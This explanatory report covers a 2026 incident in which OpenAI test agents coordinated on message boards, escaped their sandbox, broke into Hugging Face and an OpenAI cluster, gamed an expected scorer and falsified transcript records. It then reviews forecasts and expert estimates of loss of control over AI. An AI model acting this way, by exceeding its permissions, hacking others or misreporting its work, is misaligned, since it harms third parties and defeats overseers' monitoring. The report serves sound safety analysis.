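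The trouble started two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, on an internal service meant only for installing software. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed:

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
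| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of the messages and internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the internal service | Staff traced an alert to the agents and their message board, but advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
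| 8 July | Set up new message boards and got back on the internet | OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 13–19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

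The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw can't be used. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

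On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task started the main message board, where it later asked for help. Within a few hours of its first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large computing budget became an organiser. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this organiser.

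On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. The next day, agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to join the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four other services.

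Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One hesitated to run unauthorised code but did so after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it.

OpenAI did not notice the attack in time to stop it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

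OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. It locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, seeking an order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI considers the lawsuit meritless and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify at the hearing.

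### What the agents were after

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and so expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw.

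OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The agents also tried to falsify the records they expected the scorer to read. About 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. In the reasoning the researchers saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not the company's staff, but people investigating an incident would have to rely on the same records.

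### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the scope of their work. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The break-in at OpenAI's own cluster after 13 July was also out of scope. They could not run the research model themselves.

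OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgment calls in drafting, but they stand by what they wrote.

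A bigger weakness is that the investigators needed AI agents to read most of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered about 1,300. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out. The number of agents on the board is therefore probably more reliable than the account of their motives, which takes more interpretation.

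### Other incidents

Other companies besides OpenAI were affected. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, as Veiga reports. Later that week, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) described a British government safety evaluation in which agents had taken unauthorised actions online. Some of those agents invented human identities to deceive people, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

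Two more cases, both from May, became public in September. OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and made some edits while posing as one of its administrators. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its Gemini models had broken into three companies after an outside testing firm mistakenly gave them access to the open web. The models reportedly took no information.

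Because of these delays, anyone estimating the risk in June from the base rate, meaning how often such incidents had happened before, could not have counted either case.

### What METR had predicted

METR was in a better position because the leading companies had given it private information. Its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings, which we can compare with what happened:

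| METR's finding in May | What happened by July |
|---|---|
| Agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment | Agents pursued an unauthorised project for days, though in runs that OpenAI itself had started |
| They could not hide a large one from an active investigation | OpenAI uncovered the activity within about a day of the alert on 19 July |
| They could not keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down | OpenAI shut the activity down in July, but an earlier, partial clean-up had failed: agents were exchanging messages again within a day of testing resuming |
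| Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them | Agents stuck on impossible tasks started the board and did much of the work on it |
| METR knew of no agents taking drastic action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios | Agents collected passwords and access, apparently in order to pass a test |

METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible "in the coming months". It forecast the kind of event and its trigger well, but gave no specific date or place, and its summary doesn't mention large numbers of supposedly separate agents working together. The first note on OpenAI's service was already a week old when METR published.

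The reassuring findings were correct, but METR's claims about what agents could not do assumed an *active* investigation or a *high-priority* effort to stop them. OpenAI's staff had found the message board on 27 June and let the test continue, so the agents did not have to withstand such an effort. Forecasts of what agents can get away with therefore depend partly on predicting how hard people will look.

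There had been warnings about that too. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants dealt with an imagined loss of control at an AI company. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

### What surprised an investigator

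Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote a personal essay later that week about what she had got wrong before she saw the evidence. She had expected:

- a few agents escaping separately, or one agent with several helpers;
- occasional notes between agents, or a garbled report of something innocent, when there were several working message boards;
- an attempt to steal answers, when the agents mostly wanted to fool the scorer;
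- agents that cared about their own tasks, when some risked failing them to help others;
- no elaborate attempts to tamper with records, because she had never seen agents make any.

The fourth surprise was that some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left, pressing them to try experiments that might end the recruits' runs. This also seems to conflict with some of the theory, which expects an agent to protect itself in order to reach its goal. Bostrom had allowed for such cases, however, when he noted that software that can be copied may not care whether any one copy survives. The agents' eagerness for passwords and wider access fits his list of instrumental goals much better.

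For forecasting, the most important surprise is the scale, because it breaks the assumption in ordinary testing that the rate of misbehavior among isolated agents predicts how many will misbehave together. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board if left to itself (an invented figure). A test of 1,000 isolated agents would have only about a 10% chance of revealing this. A run of 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of including at least one that starts a board, and hundreds of agents that would never have started one can then join it. In July, starting a board was evidently not very rare, since agents had set up another one about five hours before the main one.

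Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, meaning a limited failure that reveals a danger before a catastrophic one, and said it might be the last. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is only her impression, since nobody knows how far away a takeover is.

Her more specific forecast is that, within six months, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thinks they might then recruit newer models and tamper with the systems that monitor them, while the company hands over more of its work to AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar timescale for when a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

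The six months run until late February 2027, so Cotra's forecast was still open in early December, and no such deployment had become public. The forecast will be hard to score even when the time is up, because agents could have the ability she forecast without using it, and a successful covert deployment would by definition be undetected. The available evidence suggests that agents still fell short of this ability in the autumn. In October, Rein (2026) wrote for METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents had left a great deal of evidence.

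### Rogue agents, training or negligence?

Others think it is wrong to describe what happened as AI going rogue. The computer scientist Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", that they communicated because training had rewarded it, and that the security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the hack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Both comments appear in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026).

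Good evidence supports Misra's view. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on shared tasks, and believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of this training. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data with one another without permission, and that training had reinforced the probing.

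But "what they were trained to do" can mean either what training rewarded or what the trainers wanted. OpenAI wanted agents to work separately on these tests and to stay inside them. If training rewarded something else, that mismatch is misalignment in the ordinary sense. Misra and Cotra could agree about what caused the behavior but disagree about whether to call it rogue.

The case for negligence is also strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software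 that ChatGPT users get.

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, so even a careful company might have failed to prevent the first escape. But a careful company would probably have stopped the test in June. Negligence explains why the agents got so far, but not why they tried to break into another company.

Suppose three people had each made a forecast at the end of May based on one of these views. Someone who expected negligence would have been right that an escape could go on for weeks without an effective response, and would also have done well on Google's case, where the testers made a mistake. But they would have had little basis for predicting what agents would do once they were out. Someone who focused on training could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would cheat, and perhaps that they would communicate,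 but would have needed training details that only OpenAI had. Someone worried about power-seeking AI would have expected agents to gather access and ignore limits, but might also have expected them to be much more discreet than these agents, which crashed a server and broadcast their plans to hundreds of others.

METR's forecast did better than any of the three views would have done alone, because METR considered the agents' abilities, their motives and the companies' safeguards together. None of the three would have led anyone to expect hundreds of agents to spend days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

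The views also lead to different predictions. If negligence was the main problem, better monitoring should make serious incidents rare. Another OpenAI case, which Rein links to, gives this some support. The monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped. If training was the main problem, agents will keep attempting such actions until companies change what they reward, and monitoring will have to catch each attempt. If Cotra is right, agents will learn to avoid the monitors, so a drop in detected incidents might mean that agents are behaving better or only that they are evading detection.

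### Was it a loss of control?

The incident wasn't a loss of control under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use. The agents operated outside anyone's control for a while, but regaining control was possible and didn't take extreme effort or sacrifice compared with the disasters that the definition is meant to cover. Hugging Face revoked their access, and OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the model. Song and colleagues would probably agree, since there was a clear path to regaining control once people looked for it. OpenAI seems to take the same view, because it describes the incident as a warning that loss of control is now *possible*.

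But the incident does count as loss of control under the literal wording of the EU's Code of Practice, because OpenAI plainly failed to direct these agents reliably. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, it was probably a deviation. OpenAI describes the cost and delay to its research only as "significant", so nobody outside the company can work out how close the incident came to the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control.

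Chin and colleagues would ask who lost control of what. OpenAI lost control of its test and, for a time, of part of its research network, mainly because the people who could have stopped the agents didn't understand what the agents were doing. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers to agents it had never agreed to host, and had to find and remove the agents before it knew whose they were.

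## How likely do experts think loss of control is, and how reliable are their estimates?

According to Bengio and colleagues, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. Published estimates of the chance of an AI disaster range from far below 1% to 99.99%, partly because people are estimating different things.

Loss of control, global catastrophe and extinction are separate events. Forecasters often define a global catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. People could lose control of AI systems without dying out, and somebody in full control of an AI system could use it to kill billions. Most published figures are for the probability of extinction, or of extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so they aren't direct estimates of how likely loss of control is.

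### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

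AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broad question, which is inconsistent because the broad question covers everything the narrow one does, and misuse as well. Naming a cause probably makes an outcome easier to imagine, which may explain the higher median. Of the survey's questions, the narrow one is the closest to loss of control, and the mismatch suggests that a change of wording can double the answer.

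Only about 15% of the people invited took part. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, repeat the criticism that those who answered may differ from those who didn't. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its method is. Selection can have a large effect. People at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% when asked a similar question beforehand, although the organisers had also changed the wording slightly.

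Other surveys suggest less concern. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team questioned over 4,000 researchers and concluded that they were not particularly concerned about an existential threat. This doesn't strictly contradict a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, since a researcher could accept that figure and still worry more about harms she considers certain. But it would be extraordinary to treat that risk as a side issue, so perhaps some researchers don't take their own numbers literally.

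### Forecasting tournaments and newer panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains that 169 people made forecasts over four months, in four stages. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions such as elections and wars. Their median forecasts for AI were:

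| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI, so more months of debate would probably not have resolved them.

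Newer forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts judged that an AI-related catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. In the rapid case, they attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one that large occurred.

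The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The answers only compare the risk with what respondents would accept, so they can't be converted into a probability. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

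In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the broad AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, and their answers probably reflect that writing more than what will happen.

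### Individual estimates

In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Other researchers then gave their own estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes three of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the "p(doom)" of some better-known people, meaning their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

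| Person | Event | Deadline or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment | Extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom" | None stated | 99.99% |
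| Elon Musk | "Doom" | None stated | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | "Doom" | None stated | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A catastrophic outcome | None stated | 10–25% |

Ranking these people by their numbers would be misleading, partly because definitions of "doom" vary. Axios points out that some people use the word for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Deadlines matter just as much. Hubinger's 10% sounds lower than Irving's 50%, but a constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. The risk may well not stay constant. It could fall if researchers learn to align AI systems, or rise as the systems become more capable.

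Hinton himself said that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun agrees that any figure is a guess, but he thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Yampolskiy is nearly certain of doom, which fits his view that AI cannot be completely safe because it is unpredictable.

Few of these people have given a figure for loss of control itself. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), but one reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 30%.

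### Carlsmith's multiplication

A forecaster can make a guess easier to examine by breaking it into steps. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he circulated in 2021 and published in 2022. The argument concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation well enough to see what power would gain them. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that all the steps before it had happened, then multiplied:

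| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
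| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The headline figure was therefore about 5% by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith added that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of successive steps, and the running product is more useful for judging loss of control than the final figure. After the fourth step, he gave a 14% chance that AI systems would do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power against people's wishes. If nobody could easily stop them, this would be bounded loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. The fifth step, in which humanity is permanently disempowered, is much closer to strict loss of control. In Carlsmith's original estimate, the trillion-dollar disaster was about two and a half times as likely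 as permanent disempowerment.

The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Multiplying six steps at 80% each gives 26%, while six at 60% each gives 5%. Most people couldn't say confidently whether a claim about AI in 2070 deserves 60% or 80%, but that choice, made at every step, changes the result more than fivefold. When reviewers assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's steps, their results differed by about six orders of magnitude.

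Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky object that splitting a claim into many steps tends to lower the overall estimate. People are reluctant to give any single step a probability of 95% or more, and they forget that each step should become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than expected, and should have a better than even chance at the fifth.

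Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle his method allows for this. A forecast of 2% can be reasonable even if the event happens. More importantly, a claim that needs six things to be true should get a lower probability than any one of them, and people tend to forget that when they find a story vivid. One way to check for bias is to split up the opposite claim. Suppose that staying safe required companies to notice a problem, agree to stop and then fix it. At 70% each, those steps would give only a 34% chance of safety. If someone gets a low probability of disaster from one list and a low probability of safety from the other, their estimates depend heavily on how they split up the claims.

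Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6%, and argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 40% or 100%. The average probability of catastrophe is then 12%, but about two times in three the true probability is 6.4% or less. The risk is therefore probably well below the average, which comes mainly from a few very dangerous possibilities.

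However, the steps may not be independent. If one unknown fact, such as how hard it is to give AI systems good goals, determined all six at once, the true product would be either 0.4% or 100%, and the average would be 50%, even though the individual estimates hadn't changed. Someone deciding whether to accept the risk should still care about the average, but the average depends on how the errors in the estimates are connected, which forecasters rarely state.

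### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these probabilities. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by stopping a company from releasing a model, should be able to explain why in terms a reasonable sceptic could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an explanation. They consider the ways a forecaster might justify the number and reject each of them. They don't object in principle to forecasting unique events, and they agree that private companies may find such forecasts useful.

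Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate. Researchers who study pandemics also have past cases to count, but human extinction by AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably produce a very low risk of extinction, but only for current technology, not for the future systems that people worry about.

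A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the relationship between size and frequency follows from physics. No comparable theory connects today's AI systems to a future loss of control, which would also depend on what companies and governments do.

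Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show how well she judges very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. G would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

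Those enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G answer different questions, so that luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Measuring this kind of skill is therefore hard but not hopeless. The lack of similar events is a more serious problem, because a thousand correct forecasts about unlikely coups and bankruptcies wouldn't show that someone understands AI.

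Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but set those aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. They say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is also a forecast with no reference class, accepted theory or track record behind it. Their remaining defence is that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. Many people would accept this for a private activity, but those who think AI companies are imposing a risk on everyone else would put the burden on the companies.

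Estimates of the risk depend on how much the forecaster expects people to do to prevent the disaster. Two people who agree about the technology could give very different figures if only one expects companies and governments to react in time. A low estimate also doesn't show that prevention is unnecessary. If everyone expected astronomers to deflect a dangerous asteroid, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect it. Forecasters can't simply leave prevention out of their estimates for AI, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. Williams's 70% is clearer than most estimates about what it assumes, since he stated his condition.

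Even rough estimates can settle some decisions. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. It would be worth paying for if that chance were above 0.1%, and nearly everyone quoted so far, including the median superforecaster, gives a higher estimate. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the chance would have to be above 10%, and experts are deeply divided over whether it is. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the critique is much stronger against expensive restrictions than against cheap precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

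Analysts could also stop asking for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends additional ways for experts to express uncertainty without choosing one number. This would make it easier to distinguish an expert who has good evidence for 10% from one who has no idea and picked 10% because it sounded moderate.

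### Does being right about capabilities earn trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are more meaningful, because people can check them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored such forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

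| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
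| Year in which AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Forecasters have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, for which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error is concerning because hacking is among the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

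Individual forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome.

Todd's results should lower our trust in low estimates of risk that assumed slow progress. Someone who gave extinction a 0.38% chance because she thought powerful AI was a century away has good reason to raise her estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had already said they would consider catastrophe about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow. However, someone who expected powerful AI soon but thought people would keep control of it has learned much less from a score on a maths test.

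In Carlsmith's table, raising only the first step, which concerns capabilities, from 65% to 100% lifts the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. The remaining uncertainty is about whether systems will seek power and whether people will stop them if they do. A record of predicting benchmark scores is little evidence of skill at predicting either. Company leaders did well in Todd's scoring, but they have inside knowledge of their own products, which would help them less in predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

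Forecasts about the misbehaviour of real agents would test experts' reliability better than forecasts about mathematics. METR's May 2026 warning about rogue deployments did fairly well on this test, and Cotra's six-month forecast will provide another result, if anyone can score it. Even a few dozen such forecasts would be limited evidence, because unauthorised behaviour that people can stop is very different from a loss of control that they can't. But they would be much more relevant to predictions of extinction than forecasts about mathematics are.

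### Assumptions in the academic literature

The estimates also depend on assumptions that experts don't always state. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed articles about existential risk from AI. They searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, in September 2024, and narrowed the 233 results to 81 by removing duplicates, checking abstracts and reading more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 articles.

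Many of the articles linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without showing how this could happen. Calculated probabilities and dates were very common. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make the articles' writers seem precise and lead policymakers to see them as "experts". Almost none of the articles discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. The reviewers conclude that policymakers should pay more attention to how companies and societies use AI now, and less to the worst imaginable outcome.

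The criticism about consciousness is fair for the articles that rely on consciousness, but the main argument for loss of control doesn't depend on it. The omission of material conditions is a more serious problem, particularly for forecasts with dates, because a limited supply of chips or electricity could delay an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, one of the few in the sample to discuss such limits, expected them to slow progress. Todd's figures suggest that they hadn't slowed it much by late 2026. Some of the neglected social conditions, such as competition between companies, would increase the risk.

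Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings with words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", so readers can't tell whether a fault appears in 20 of the articles or 60. They acknowledge that the two databases don't cover every publication or scientific view, and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. The review left out preprints, company reports and online essays, where much of the debate about loss of control takes place. Its search terms, such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", could also miss technical articles on shutting down agents. The search took place almost two years before the break-ins of July 2026, so the sample contains nothing written in response to them.

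## What do comparisons with pandemics and viruses show?

Nobody can estimate the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems by counting past cases, so people often compare it to more familiar risks, such as disease. A virus spreads on its own, can kill millions and is hard to get rid of, and most adults remember COVID-19. In 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

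The comparison supports some claims about AI much better than others. The difference lies in how arguments of this kind work.

### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form:

1. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known ways.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

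In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they also had living creatures. The argument was weak because he had little idea which of these similarities, if any, had anything to do with supporting life.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse suggested setting out the source and the target side by side. For one of the arguments about AI, that looks like this:

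| | Virus (source) | AI system (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Other hosts can carry copies of it | Other computers can run copies of it |
| Known difference | It cannot plan | It can plan |
| Known difference | It needs living cells | It needs chips and electricity |
| Conclusion | It is hard to remove once established | It may be hard to remove once established |

Hesse was mainly interested in how the entries within a column relate to one another. She required a causal link in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, with no essential part of that link known to be missing in the target. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. By Hesse's standard, the analogy failed when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

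Requiring a causal link may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction, but he had a strong correlation and proposed an experiment to test his guess.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, requires a clear relationship that can be generalised, which is a slightly looser standard. In practice, the arguer must explain how the shared features connect to the conclusion in the source case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

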